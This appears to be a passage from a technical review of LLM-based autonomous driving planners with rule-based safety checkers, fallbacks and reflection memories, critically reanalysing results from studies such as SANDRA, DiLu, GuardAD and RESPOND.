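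In this system, a program generates several possible futures for each available highway-env action. Some assume ordinary traffic, and others assume a danger such as a nearby driver braking hard or cutting in, or a blocked lane. The program estimates distances and collision risk with simple equations of motion and gives the language model a short list of these futures. The model picks one and returns a *forecast*, which contains an action, a period of validity (the horizon), a fallback action and conditions for abandoning the plan.

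The conditions use a fixed notation that ordinary code can test, and the code checks them against live traffic at every step. For example, front_gap_ge:12.0 requires a gap of at least 12 m to the car ahead, and min_ttc_lt:2.0 cancels the forecast when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. The code also cancels the forecast when its horizon has passed or when the gap, time to collision and lane differ too much from the forecast. The car then switches to the fallback within one step, and the system requests a new forecast. The model can request more or less tolerance for these differences, but it can't switch off the conditions.

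However, it does write those conditions. A minimum gap of 12 m at 20 m/s is about half the 24.7 m that SANDRA's traffic rule requires behind a car at the same speed. The code would reliably enforce this condition even though it is too weak. A separate override for immediate safety violations provides some protection.

Qiu and Schotten tested horizons from 1 to 12 seconds with GPT-5.4 mini, using ten 20-second runs for each. Their main measure is

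effective lag = forecast time + live decision time − horizon

The live decision time comes from a second language-model call, which the main version makes at every step to decide whether to follow the current forecast. In the table below, the reported lag plus the horizon equals the time the two calls took.

| Horizon | Effective lag | Time for both calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
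| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about four seconds at every horizon, so the lag falls almost entirely because the formula subtracts a longer horizon. At zero lag, a forecast lasts as long as the calls take, so the next one could be ready when it expires. The lag helps in choosing a horizon, but Qiu and Schotten calculated it from measured times and describe no test in which forecasts reached the simulated car late.

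A longer horizon also can't make up for the delay of the second call, because that call repeats at every one-second step. With the default three-second horizon, the two calls together took 3.40 seconds, while a version that replayed forecasts without the second call took 1.78 seconds. The second call therefore seems to add about 1.6 seconds, which is longer than the step it is meant to control. Only the coded conditions are fast enough to protect the car while that call runs.

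There were no collisions at any horizon. GPT-5.4 mini also had none when it chose every action directly, and Qiu and Schotten do not claim that their system is safer. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent. Qiu and Schotten do conclude that the conditions and the fallback together keep the car safe, because switching off the test for differences from the forecast caused no collisions. But they never switched off the conditions themselves, and direct driving without any conditions caused no collisions either. When they replayed forecasts from another model, Qwen3-235B, with the conditions in force, one of the ten runs had a collision.

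## How often proposals are rejected, and what rejection costs

A clean collision record doesn't show how often a language model proposes dangerous maneuvers, because the checker and the fallback also help prevent collisions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. A validator approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot executes only valid plans, however many invalid ones GPT-4 writes. Judging the model itself requires counting rejections, which can be done in several ways.

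The *first-proposal rejection rate* is the share of decisions in which the model's top choice fails the check. The *all-fail rate* is the share in which every maneuver on its ranked list fails. The *fallback rate* is the share of time steps on which the car carries out the fallback.

Suppose a model ranks three maneuvers at each of ten decisions, and each decision controls the car for five time steps:

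| Decisions | Result of the check | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | top choice passes | top choice |
| 7 and 8 | top choice fails, next one passes | next choice |
| 9 | all three fail | fallback |
| 10 | answer arrives too late to check | fallback |

The top choice failed in decisions 7, 8 and 9, so the first-proposal rejection rate is 30 percent. The all-fail rate is 10 percent. The fallback ran for 10 of the 50 steps, so the fallback rate is 20 percent. A longer list of options could lower the all-fail rate without improving the model's top choice, and a slow connection would raise the fallback rate even if every proposal were good.

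Rejection rates also depend on the checker. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a study of programs that block risky actions in simplified decision problems, applies the same programs to a random, a greedy and a timid agent and reports the share of actions the programs allow. Comparing two language models would likewise require using the same checker and the same traffic for both.

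### Which studies count rejections

Lin and colleagues come closest to reporting all three rates. Their tests of SANDRA on recorded traffic give the first-proposal and all-fail rates, and their simulations give the fallback rate. Atsuta and colleagues report that nine of GPT-4o's 133 lane changes were infeasible at first and that their planner finally rejected two, but these figures cover only lane changes. Zhang and colleagues' GuardAD uses a violation to construct an alternative action instead of vetoing the proposal, so the closest equivalent to a count of rejections would be a count of violations. Sun and colleagues count hard braking per route, but this count includes both overrides by their hard rules and ordinary braking by CARLA's Traffic Manager.

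Wang and colleagues report none of the three rates, but their second case study gives indirect evidence. GPT-4 had to move into a neighboring lane by interacting with the cars there. The full system had no collisions, while 23.1 percent of runs without the fallback ended in one, so the fallback probably prevented crashes in a substantial share of runs. The sample is tiny, though. The paper gives 17 episodes, but 23.1 percent fits three runs out of 13 and doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 17.

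*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) gives an example of fuller reporting, though for traffic signals rather than driving. In its system, a language model suggests signal changes when traffic becomes unusual, and a filter accepts or adjusts them. The filter accepted 84.2 percent of suggestions under balanced demand but only 68.5 percent during a sudden surge. The system also consulted the model more often in a surge, in 46.9 percent of cases compared with 18.6 percent. Multiplying the consultation rate by the share of suggestions not accepted suggests that the filter had to correct the model in about 3 percent of all decisions under balanced demand and 15 percent in a surge. No constraint violations remained after filtering in either case, so the final safety figure doesn't show this difference. Testing a driving checker mostly in light traffic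 could similarly fail to show how often it must correct the model in harder conditions.

### SANDRA on recorded urban traffic

Lin and colleagues took 800 scenes from MONA, a dataset of recorded urban traffic. In each scene, they picked a random vehicle, removed it from the recording and asked the model to decide in its place. They then checked the model's three ranked pairs of actions against the recorded paths of the other vehicles.

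With GPT-4o, all three pairs failed in 0.2 percent of scenes, or one or two scenes in 800, averaged over runs with no user command, with "driving aggressively" and with "driving cautiously". The cautious command produced more safe proposals than the aggressive command or no command. Putting the traffic rules in the prompt made the top choice slightly more likely to pass.

Lin and colleagues also break down the results by "action type", in percent:

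| Action type | Top choice safe | At least one of three safe | Top choice matches the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 90.8 | 98.8 | 51.8 |
| ACCELERATE | 85.5 | 97.9 | 11.0 |
| DECELERATE | 92.0 | 99.0 | 25.0 |
| FOLLOW-LANE | 90.5 | 98.8 | 40.4 |
| LEFT-LANE | 83.9 | 98.2 | 1.8 |
| RIGHT-LANE | 74.3 | 97.1 | 0.0 |

"Action type" in the table appears to mean what the recorded human driver did, not what the model proposed. The 800 scenes contain about eight changes to the left and five to the right. If each scene appeared in seven test configurations, there would be 56 and 35 cases, and all six lane-change percentages in the table match whole numbers of cases out of 56 or 35. For example, 26 of 35 is 74.3 percent. If so, the last row doesn't show that the checker rejected about a quarter of the model's proposals to change to the right lane. Lin and colleagues do seem to read the table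 as describing the model's proposals, since they explain the high score for DECELERATE by saying that slowing down preserves the distance to the car ahead.

The last row therefore describes only five scenes, in which a human driver moved right. The models' top choice never matched the driver's, and it failed the check in nine of 35 cases. The table doesn't give a rejection rate for lane changes that a model proposed.

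Weighting the rows by how often each action occurs gives a rejection rate of about 10 percent for first proposals. This average probably includes two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen3, that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on human driving from the highD highway dataset. After fine-tuning, more than 99 percent of each model's first proposals were safe. If both models are among the seven configurations, the checker must have rejected about 14 percent of first proposals in the other five.

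Several features of the test keep these rates low. The check covers only one second (25 steps of 0.04 seconds), and few maneuvers lead to a crash that soon. The checker also uses the other vehicles' actual future paths, and it leaves out the traffic rules, which could only have added rejections.

Lin and colleagues found no drop in the share of safe proposals when they lengthened the horizon from 10 steps to 50, although a longer horizon should make the test stricter. They attribute this to short horizons often leaving too little time to complete a lane change. In 0.4 seconds, a car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves only 0.32 m, so a car in the middle of its lane can't reach the next one. The checker then rejects the lane change even on an empty road. The first-proposal rejection rate doesn't distinguish these rejections from rejections of lane changes into another car.

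### Six seconds on a simulated highway

Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, which has no rule-based safety checker, in the highway-env simulator. They tested both on three roads, one with four lanes and lighter traffic, one with four lanes and dense traffic, and one with five lanes and dense traffic. Each system drove each road 30 times, three times from each of ten random starting situations. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 steps of 0.2 seconds without a collision. SANDRA used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with the command "do not change lanes too often".

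Each cell below gives the results for these three roads in that order. The distances are averages over successful runs only.

| System | Successful runs (%) | Fallback rate (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7 | none | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 |
| SANDRA, most-likely prediction, no rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3 | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3 | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 |
| SANDRA, most-likely prediction, rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100 | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1 | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 |
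| SANDRA, set-based prediction, no rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9 | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction, rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8 | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 |

Since each decision here controls the car for one step, the fallback rate is the same as the all-fail rate, apart from failed calls to the model. With set-based prediction and no traffic rules, the rate is 3.8 to 7.9 percent, compared with 0.2 percent on recorded traffic. Vehicles in the simulated traffic are often closer together, and the checker has to allow for the worst that other drivers might do.

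Adding the traffic rules to the set-based check raised the fallback rate to about 26 percent. In lighter traffic, the distance driven fell from 113.6 to 85.6 m, so the average speed fell from about 19 to 14 m/s. Lin and colleagues explain that most highway-env runs begin with the car too close to the one ahead, so it spends the first few steps emergency braking until the gap is large enough.

The short runs exaggerate the effect of rejection. A fallback rate of 26 percent is about eight steps, or 1.6 seconds. If the car used the fallback for the first eight steps of highway-env's usual 40-second run and never again, the rate would be 4 percent. Nobody has reported such a run, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain once the car has a legal gap. Other drivers could also cut in and reduce the gap again.

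The set-based runs had no collisions even without the rules, so the rules could not reduce collisions. They did increase the time the car kept a safe distance, from 19.6–25.0 steps out of 30 to 27.6–28.4. The car still obeyed all three rules at once on only about two thirds of the steps.

Most of the remaining violations are of the rule against abrupt braking. With set-based prediction and no traffic rules in the check, the car broke this rule on 13.8 to 16.3 of the 30 steps, although the fallback ran for no more than 2.4 steps. Accepted maneuvers must therefore have caused most of the harsh braking, possibly because the strengthened SLOWER action is used both as the fallback and to carry out an accepted DECELERATE. The fallback rate alone would then greatly understate how uncomfortable the ride was.

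Including the rules lowered these violations to between 4.7 and 6.7 steps, but partly because Lin and colleagues' formula counts abrupt braking as justified whenever the fallback causes it. If the evaluation used that definition and every fallback step involved abrupt braking, total abrupt braking in lighter traffic fell only from about 15 steps to between 12 and 13, a difference a passenger would hardly have noticed.

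### What 30 runs can show

On the four-lane road with dense traffic, DiLu crashed in 14 of 30 runs and SANDRA with set-based prediction crashed in none, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In lighter traffic, DiLu crashed twice and SANDRA did not crash. That gap could be due to chance, because if the two systems were equally safe, both crashes would still be DiLu's about one time in four.

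SANDRA without set-based prediction or traffic rules crashed five times in lighter traffic, compared with two crashes for DiLu. A difference at least this large in DiLu's favor would arise by chance about one time in five, and SANDRA did better on the other two roads. DiLu's figures for lighter traffic are also inconsistent. Its 28 successful runs of 30 steps would alone bring the average across all 30 runs to 28.0 collision-free steps, but Lin and colleagues report 27.7. So there is no good evidence that this check made driving more dangerous, but it didn't make driving safe, since the car crashed in 18 of 90 runs across the three roads. The check assumed that other cars would hold their speed, so a maneuver could pass and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash when another car braked.

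Thirty runs without a crash are weak evidence of a low crash rate. If the true rate were 10 percent per run, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of seeing no crashes in 30 runs. The three repeats of each starting situation may also have gone much the same way. If the repeats add no information, there are only ten independent runs, and the crash rate could be as high as about 26 percent. Each run lasts only six seconds, so a 10 percent crash rate would mean roughly one crash per minute of driving. The case for SANDRA's set-based prediction therefore depends on the reachability argument and its assumptions, which 30 short runs can do little to confirm.

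### Checking every maneuver without a language model

Lin and colleagues timed a program that tests all twelve of SANDRA's action pairs in random order. It finished in less time than GPT-4o took to rank three of them, but they did not use it to drive. An important control would run the same checker and fallback over random proposals, or over a fixed order such as "keep speed in this lane, then slow down, then change lanes". If this system also avoided every collision and covered about the same distance, GPT-4o would have contributed little to the results in highway-env. This comparison has not been reported for any of the language-model systems described so far.

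A very simple proposer may do well. In the MONA scenes, 62.1 percent of drivers kept their speed and 98.4 percent stayed in their lane. Proposing KEEP and FOLLOW-LANE every time would therefore match the human driver in at least 60 percent of scenes, whereas the models' top choices matched in slightly under 40 percent. When the driver accelerated, the models' top choices matched 11.0 percent of the time, not much better than picking one of the twelve pairs at random (8.3 percent). The fine-tuned models may score high on safety partly because they learned to propose keeping speed and lane, which is usually safe for one second.

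Slow driving is also often enough to complete a run in highway-env. Gemma3-12B, one of the overcautious models in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, completed 91 and 94 percent of its runs on two highway tasks without a checker and without ever changing lanes. Qwen3-14B drove faster and completed 87 and 72 percent. Results for a control would therefore have to include speed as well as collisions, because a program that always proposed SLOWER might score very well on collisions alone.

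Safety checkers were used with simpler driving systems before anyone attached one to a language model. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a verifier and several layers of fallback for hand-written driving behaviors. In one test, the verifier found that a lane change to the left would leave no safe way out if another vehicle behaved as badly as possible, so the car followed its lane instead. One baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses SANDRA's procedure without the language model. It sorts the actions by the value that a learned policy assigns to them and executes the first safe one.

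### Studies that compared sources of proposals

Researchers in reinforcement learning have run comparisons close to the missing control. *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (2024), which concerns streets where buildings and parked vehicles can hide other traffic, tests the same checker with learned drivers and with drivers that follow fixed formulas. The best learned driver's collision rate, adjusted for speed, was 42.5 percent lower than that of a standard car-following formula with the same checker. It was also 50.5 percent lower than that of a second learned driver, which implies that the second driver's rate was about 16 percent higher than the formula's. A learned source of proposals can therefore improve on a simple one, but only one of these two learned drivers did better than the formula.

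The benefit of a trained driver may also disappear in heavy traffic. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a trained driver with a rule-based lane changer, both with safety checks. As traffic became denser, both slowed to nearly the speed of a car that only follows the one ahead. When hardly any lane change is safe, the checker leaves few options, so the method of choosing between them matters less.

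*LLM-Assist* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison with a language model. It builds on PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that generates 15 plans from three positions in the lane and five speeds. PDM-Closed simulates each plan assuming that other vehicles hold their speed, scores the results and follows the best plan. When the best score is too low, LLM-Assist prompts GPT-3 for new parameters, such as a longer following distance, and scores the resulting plans with the same simulator.

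In 1,114 nuPlan scenarios with traffic that didn't react to the car, the planner alone scored 92.51 out of 100. With GPT-3 setting its parameters, it scored 93.05. The collision score rose from 98.05 to 98.31 percent, a difference of about three scenarios. When GPT-3 wrote the trajectory, the total fell to 90.11. A newer model might help more, but here the simulator and fifteen rule-based plans account for nearly all of the performance.

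Zheng and colleagues report that PDM-Closed does well in common traffic but struggles in unusually hard scenarios, where PlanAgent, their planner that uses GPT-4V, does better. Like PDM-Closed, PlanAgent scores its plans in a simulation, but the two systems differ in more than the source of their proposals.

Sharan and colleagues also gave the simulator 8,505 rule-based plans at each step instead of 15, and the score dropped from 92.51 to 77.78. The car made more progress, but the share of scenarios in which it kept an acceptable time to collision fell from 93.11 to 62.89 percent. They suspect the cause is the assumption that other vehicles hold their speed. With thousands of plans, one is more likely to score very well only because that assumption is wrong.

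This result suggests that checking everything is not always better. The problem should be smaller for SANDRA, which has only twelve pairs and takes the first that passes instead of searching for the highest score. But its reachability test can accept a maneuver that has no safe execution. If GPT-4o tends to rank sensible maneuvers first, the system may avoid some of the mistakes it would make with a random order. A short list written by an engineer might work just as well, as PDM-Closed's fifteen plans did.

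### Preferences, commands and context

The best reason to use a language model is to choose among safe maneuvers. A checker can establish that keeping speed and changing lanes are both safe, but it has no information about whether the passenger is late or feels sick. GPT-4o can use a command given in ordinary language, and its response to "driving cautiously" in the MONA test suggests that commands affect its proposals.

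Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the car ended up doing what the passenger asked. In highway-env, GPT-4o was instructed not to change lanes too often, yet lane changes made up a larger share of SANDRA's actions than of DiLu's. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the check is not too restrictive. It could also mean that the checker often rejected GPT-4o's first choice and that a lane change was next on the list. Each rejection moves the car further from the model's preferred action, so frequent rejection of the first proposal would undermine their argument even if the checker almost never rejected every proposal.

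Simple commands may not require a model call at every step. A language model could translate "drive faster" into a preference ranking of the twelve pairs once, at the start of the trip, and the checker could use that ranking until the passenger said something else. This would avoid most of the delay, but the model could no longer respond to the scene. Calling it repeatedly makes more sense when the scene includes something important that positions and speeds don't convey, such as a police officer waving traffic through or a ball rolling into the street. Highway-env contains nothing of this kind, so even running the missing control there could not test the model's most plausible advantage.

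## What the model is told after a rejection, and whether it improves

Suppose a language model proposes LANE_LEFT, and the checker rejects it because a van is approaching from behind in the left lane. If the system then tests the next maneuver on a ranked list, as SANDRA does, the model isn't told about the van and may propose the same lane change at the next step. If the system instead re-queries the model, it adds information about the van to the prompt, but only for the current decision.

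A *reflection memory* stores a lesson from the mistake, and the system adds that lesson to later prompts when the traffic looks similar. Developers can also retrain the model on many such cases, so that it proposes better maneuvers without a reminder.

### A safer car or a better model

Each of these responses can make the car safer without improving the model's own proposals. Suppose the checker rejects the first proposal in 20 of 100 decisions. The fallback runs 20 times if the system goes straight to it, but only four times if the system re-queries the model and 16 of the second answers pass. If the checker again rejects 20 first proposals in the next 100 decisions, the model is no better than before. Only a drop in the rejection rate for first proposals would show that the model had improved.

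Rejections may fall because a car that has become more cautious gets into fewer difficult situations, even though the model would make the same mistake in the same scene. Replaying a fixed set of scenes with and without the feedback would rule this out. The results should also include speed, so that constant slowing is not mistaken for improvement.

### A lane change in stages

Wang and colleagues call their re-query "in-context safety learning", meaning that the model learns from its prompt without changes to its weights. In their first case study, GPT-4 receives the result of the controller's check whether or not the lane passes. They did not measure whether this feedback improved its next choice. Their second case study includes a version without the feedback for comparison.

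The task is to move into a neighboring lane when the gap depends on what other drivers do. A *state machine*, a fixed set of stages and the permitted moves between them, structures the maneuver. In "Stay", the car remains in its lane but can change speed to reach a better gap. In "Attempt", it moves midway between the two lanes and waits to see how the car behind in the target lane reacts. In "Finish", it completes the lane change.

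Wang and colleagues describe one run in which the ego vehicle's goal is to move left, but there is too little space. The language model chooses "Stay", and the ego vehicle accelerates past a car in the left lane. The model then switches to "Attempt" and predicts that the driver behind will cooperate. Finally, it switches to "Finish", and the ego vehicle moves into the left lane.

Before each switch, the model checks that the state machine allows it and compares the time to collision with a threshold. Guided by a few human-labeled examples, it also predicts whether nearby drivers are cooperative or aggressive from their times to collision over the past three steps. A separate *reflection module* enforces the state and safety checks. If a decision fails either check, the module corrects it and sends feedback. The motion planner must still find a safe trajectory afterwards.

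The module does not overrule the model's judgment of other drivers. In the example run, the model updated its estimate of the collision time after judging the other driver cooperative, so an overly optimistic judgment could also weaken the safety check. Despite its name, the module does not build up a reflection memory; the system's memory holds earlier observations of other cars.

| Version | Lane changes completed | Runs with a collision |
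|---|---|---|
| Drive Like a Human | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Full system | 100% | 0% |
| Without reflection module | 92.3% | 0% |
| Without fallback | 76.9% | 23.1% |

The figures for Drive Like a Human fit the stated 17 episodes, with seven lane changes completed and eight collisions. The figures for the two reduced versions fit 13 episodes each instead, with 12 lane changes completed without reflection and 10 without the fallback. If those versions did have 13 episodes each, the whole effect of the reflection module is one lane change that the car did not complete without it. Even if the module made no difference, a single failure among 17 full-system runs and 13 runs without reflection would occur in a run without reflection 43 percent of the time.

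The fallback had a larger effect than the reflection module. All three collisions happened in the version without the fallback, but that would occur about 7 percent of the time by chance. The reflection module had no measured effect on collisions, which were zero with and without it. Removing the reflection module removes both a check and the feedback, so even a large difference would not have shown that the feedback improved the model's proposals.

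### Stop, remove or ask again

In GuardAD, Zhang and colleagues compare three ways to respond when the model's answer breaks a constraint, using the DriveLM model on the VRU-Accident videos. One version forces a conservative action, such as a stop. Another removes every action that breaks a constraint and takes the model's highest-scoring remaining action. The standard version queries the model again with an instruction based on the constraint. Each cell in the table gives GPT-4o's judgment followed by Qwen-3's.

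| Response to a violation | Accident rate (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.13 / 81.28 | 42.42 / 17.99 |
| Forced stop | 28.74 / 30.17 | 38.16 / 14.56 |
| Violating actions removed | 40.26 / 46.52 | 51.24 / 38.16 |
| Re-query | 35.61 / 32.80 | 52.21 / 42.36 |

The forced stop had the lowest accident rate but a lower task score than having no guard, and Zhang and colleagues reject it as too conservative. The re-query had the best task score. It achieved 81 percent of the forced stop's reduction in the accident rate with GPT-4o and 95 percent with Qwen-3. Most of the accidents that remained with the forced stop presumably happened when the logic found no violation, so a better response to violations would not have prevented them.

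The re-query's advantage over removal is harder to explain, because the action chosen after removal always satisfies the constraints, while GuardAD does not check the second answer. The instruction may have led the model to choose stronger actions, such as stopping instead of slowing down. The judges may also have favored answers that mentioned the hazard.

The re-query tests whether the model follows instructions more than it tests the model's judgment, because an instruction to stop or slow down contains most of the answer. GuardAD adds this instruction only to the current prompt, so the comparison provides no evidence that the model's first answer improves at the next decision.

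Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the logic found a violation, but their timings allow a rough estimate. GuardAD increased the average time per answer by about 30 percent, from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds for DriveLM and from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds for Dolphins. If a second call takes as long as the first, GuardAD re-queried the model on at most 30 percent of answers. GuardAD changes only the answers it re-queries, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with the 57-point drop in Dolphins' accident rate. The second calls may have been much faster, or the timings may come from a different sample.

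### Feedback for the next decision

In Reason–Imagine–Act, Sun and colleagues pass the result of each check on to the next decision by including a short record of recent decisions, executed variants and simulation results in the prompt. In one example message, the world model predicted a side collision during a lane change and the system chose mild braking. Sun and colleagues include this record partly to stop the model from switching back and forth between lanes.

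They describe the process as iterative self-correction, but none of their tests removes only the feedback. The only relevant test removes the whole world-model check, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the check itself. They could have measured the feedback's effect with little extra work by keeping the check but leaving its results out of the next prompt.

### DiLu: lessons written after a crash

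*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) has the best-known reflection memory for driving, and it needs no checker. It uses GPT-3.5 to drive and GPT-4 to write the lessons. Each memory pairs a text description of a scene with the reasoning that leads to a good decision there. People write the first few memories.

At each decision, a program converts a description of the current scene into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the memories with the closest vectors and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. GPT-3.5 then reasons about the scene and picks one of highway-env's five actions.

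The system adds new memories only after a drive ends. If there was no collision or other hazardous incident, it stores several of the drive's decisions as good examples. If the car crashed, GPT-4 receives the scene and GPT-3.5's original reasoning, explains what went wrong, and writes a corrected decision and advice for avoiding the same error. Without a checker, a risky decision that happened to end well can still be stored as a good example.

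Wen and colleagues measured how many of 30 one-second steps the car completed before a crash, with ten runs per setting. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 never finished, and the median was below five steps. Performance improved as the memory grew from 5 to 20 to 40 entries. With 40 entries, the median was 25 steps with one example per prompt and 27 with three, and the car finished nearly every run with five examples per prompt. DiLu has no checker, so these results are indirect evidence that the proposals improved. They are not a rejection rate, because an unsafe proposal does not always cause a crash.

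A smaller test separates the two kinds of memory. It starts with 20 initial memories and adds examples from successful drives, corrections of mistakes, or both. The numbers are steps completed:

| Memories | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 initial | 3.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| plus 12 successes | 7.0 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| plus 6 corrections | 7.75 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| plus both | 7.8 | 24.5 | 30.0 |

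Six corrections helped almost as much as twelve successes, so a correction may be more useful than an ordinary good example. But adding the corrections to the successes didn't change the median. Even with both, about a quarter of the runs ended within eight steps.

### SafeDrive: lessons from disagreeing with a human

*SafeDrive* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead triggers reflection when the model's choice differs from a human driver's. GPT-4 chooses an action for a scene from recorded traffic on a highway, at an intersection or in a roundabout. If the choice matches what the driver did next, the system stores it. Otherwise, a reflection module works out why they differ and stores the correction. Like DiLu, the system searches for scenes with similar descriptions, but each scene also includes a written assessment of the risk from every nearby vehicle.

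GPT-4 receives a correction whenever its choice differs from the human driver's, even without a crash or rejection. This makes corrections easy to collect, but they don't depend on whether the choice was dangerous. GPT-4 is corrected for slowing down safely when the human did not, and a risky choice goes uncorrected if the human made it too.

The table gives the results for the intersection, highway and roundabout scenes, in that order:

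| Version | Safe decisions (%) | Matches the human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.27 / 77.46 / 69.23 | 68.18 / 70.42 / 53.85 |
| With memory | 86.36 / 81.84 / 80.77 | 81.82 / 87.32 / 76.93 |
| With risk assessment | 95.46 / 100 / 100 | 63.29 / 61.41 / 69.23 |
| With both | 100 / 100 / 100 | 86.36 / 86.21 / 84.61 |

Memory increased agreement with the human driver more than it increased safety, as one would expect from this trigger. The risk assessment had a much larger effect on safety than memory did, although it is only text in the prompt and SafeDrive has no checker.

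The samples also seem to be small. The safety rates are consistent with 22 scenes at intersections and 26 in roundabouts. With those sample sizes, memory would account for two more safe decisions at intersections and three more in roundabouts. Zhou and colleagues do not test reflection separately from the rest of the memory or vary the number of memories. The test is open loop, so it cannot show whether the recorded traffic would have had to brake because of GPT-4's choice.

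### RESPOND: from a crash to a rule

DiLu can miss a relevant memory when similar scenes are worded differently. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text with a grid of numbers, three lanes wide and five segments long, centered on the ego vehicle. Each cell has a risk level from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical).

The memory has two layers. One stores complete grids, each with an action. The other stores smaller patterns, such as "danger in front" or "left side occupied", that can apply to many grids. When the risk in front or behind is high and the current grid exactly matches a stored one, the system executes the stored action without calling the language model. If only a smaller pattern matches, the system applies rules to that pattern to narrow the permitted actions, and GPT-4o-mini chooses among them.

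A collision or safety violation triggers a new lesson. After a crash during a lane change, a program marks that side as unsafe for the pattern and adds a mirrored lesson for the other side. Mirroring doubles the number of lessons but ignores rules that treat the two sides differently, such as a ban on passing on the right. For other crashes, GPT-4o receives the scenes before and after the impact, the action taken and the state of the object hit. It then writes a better action, which the system stores at the highest confidence level.

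That confidence doesn't come from a test. The next time the same grid comes up, the car may carry out GPT-4o's correction without any model processing the scene again. The grid also assigns the same level to a vehicle in the next lane whether its calculated risk is 0.67 or 0.98, a difference that could matter.

Chen and colleagues report how often the car completed 30 one-second steps in highway-env without a collision:

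| Road | No memory | Complete grids only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, density 2.0 | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Five lanes, density 2.5 | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| Five lanes, density 3.0 | 35% | 50% | 70% |

These figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs. If so, the rise from 35 to 70 percent on the densest road is unlikely to be chance, but a gap like that between 50 and 70 percent would arise by chance about one time in six.

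This is good evidence that the memory made the system safer, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o-mini itself improved, because stored actions replace the model's proposals and stored patterns restrict them. In effect, each crash adds an entry to a checker. When Chen and colleagues switched off the rules that filter the model's choices, it attempted unsafe lane changes in 20 to 30 percent of high-risk cases. They do not report whether that share fell as the memory grew, which would have directly tested whether the model improved.

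### Can one crash prevent the next?

Chen and colleagues claim that RESPOND can generalize from a single crash. To test this, they forced one kind of collision, let the system store a lesson, and then tried similar scenes with different lane counts or traffic densities. Both layers together eliminated all repeated front and rear collisions and 97 percent of repeated side collisions. Complete grids alone eliminated 57 percent, and DiLu's text memories eliminated about 30 percent.

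The claim holds only for repeats of the same kind of crash. The full system still failed in 20 and 30 percent of ordinary runs on the five-lane roads. It had collected its lessons on the four-lane road, so in denser traffic it evidently met dangers that those lessons did not cover or made corrections that did not work.

The result for side collisions is also partly built into the design. If the lesson forbids a left lane change whenever a certain pattern appears, the car cannot repeat that crash in a matching scene, even when a left lane change would be safe. Chen and colleagues do not count the safe maneuvers that the lessons blocked. The full system averaged 16.90 m/s on the four-lane road, so it did not succeed by driving very slowly. A version with a sportier style averaged 19.39 m/s but completed only 80 percent of its runs.

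The RESPOND paper's comparison of learning speed is weaker still. It reports that RESPOND needed six collisions and DiLu about 40, and calls this a roughly sevenfold improvement. But Wen and colleagues describe 40 memories for DiLu, not 40 collisions, and those memories can include successful drives. The note to the comparison defines the count as the collisions needed to reach a 70 percent success rate, but RESPOND already reached that rate on the four-lane road with no memory.

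Chen and colleagues also tested RESPOND on 53 dangerous lane changes from the highD recordings. Experts judged its choice safer than the human driver's in 45 of them. The system did not rely on stored lessons here, so the test does not measure learning. The selection of scenes also favored RESPOND. In every scene, the human's lane change left the car behind less than four seconds from a collision, so staying in the lane would often have looked safer.

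### Memories that make driving worse

More recent work suggests that a reflection memory can't be judged well from a single set of memories. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) changes only the memory of a language-model planner and repeats the comparison with ten separate pools of past experience.

On a merging road, each type of memory beat the version without memory in only one pool out of ten and did significantly worse in five. Averaged over the pools, memory lowered the safety result by about 0.20, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. A test on only the best pool would have shown a clear benefit.

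Meaningless filler text in the prompt changed safety on the merging road by about as much as the memories did. Safety also varied with how often the planner chose SLOWER early in the run. These results suggest that added text can change how readily a model brakes, whether or not it contains a useful lesson. DiLu compared a prompt with no examples to one with five, so its results can't separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

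The quality of the lessons may also matter. *XMind* (2026) checks what a different action would have led to before it stores a recommendation, which RESPOND does not do. Without this check, success fell from 83.3 to 78.9 percent. These percentages are consistent with 90 runs. If so, the difference is four runs, which could easily be due to chance. On the same assumption, memories from matching scenarios raised success by six runs, from 83.3 to 90.0 percent. Checking lessons before storing them is sensible, but the four-run difference is only weak evidence that it helps.

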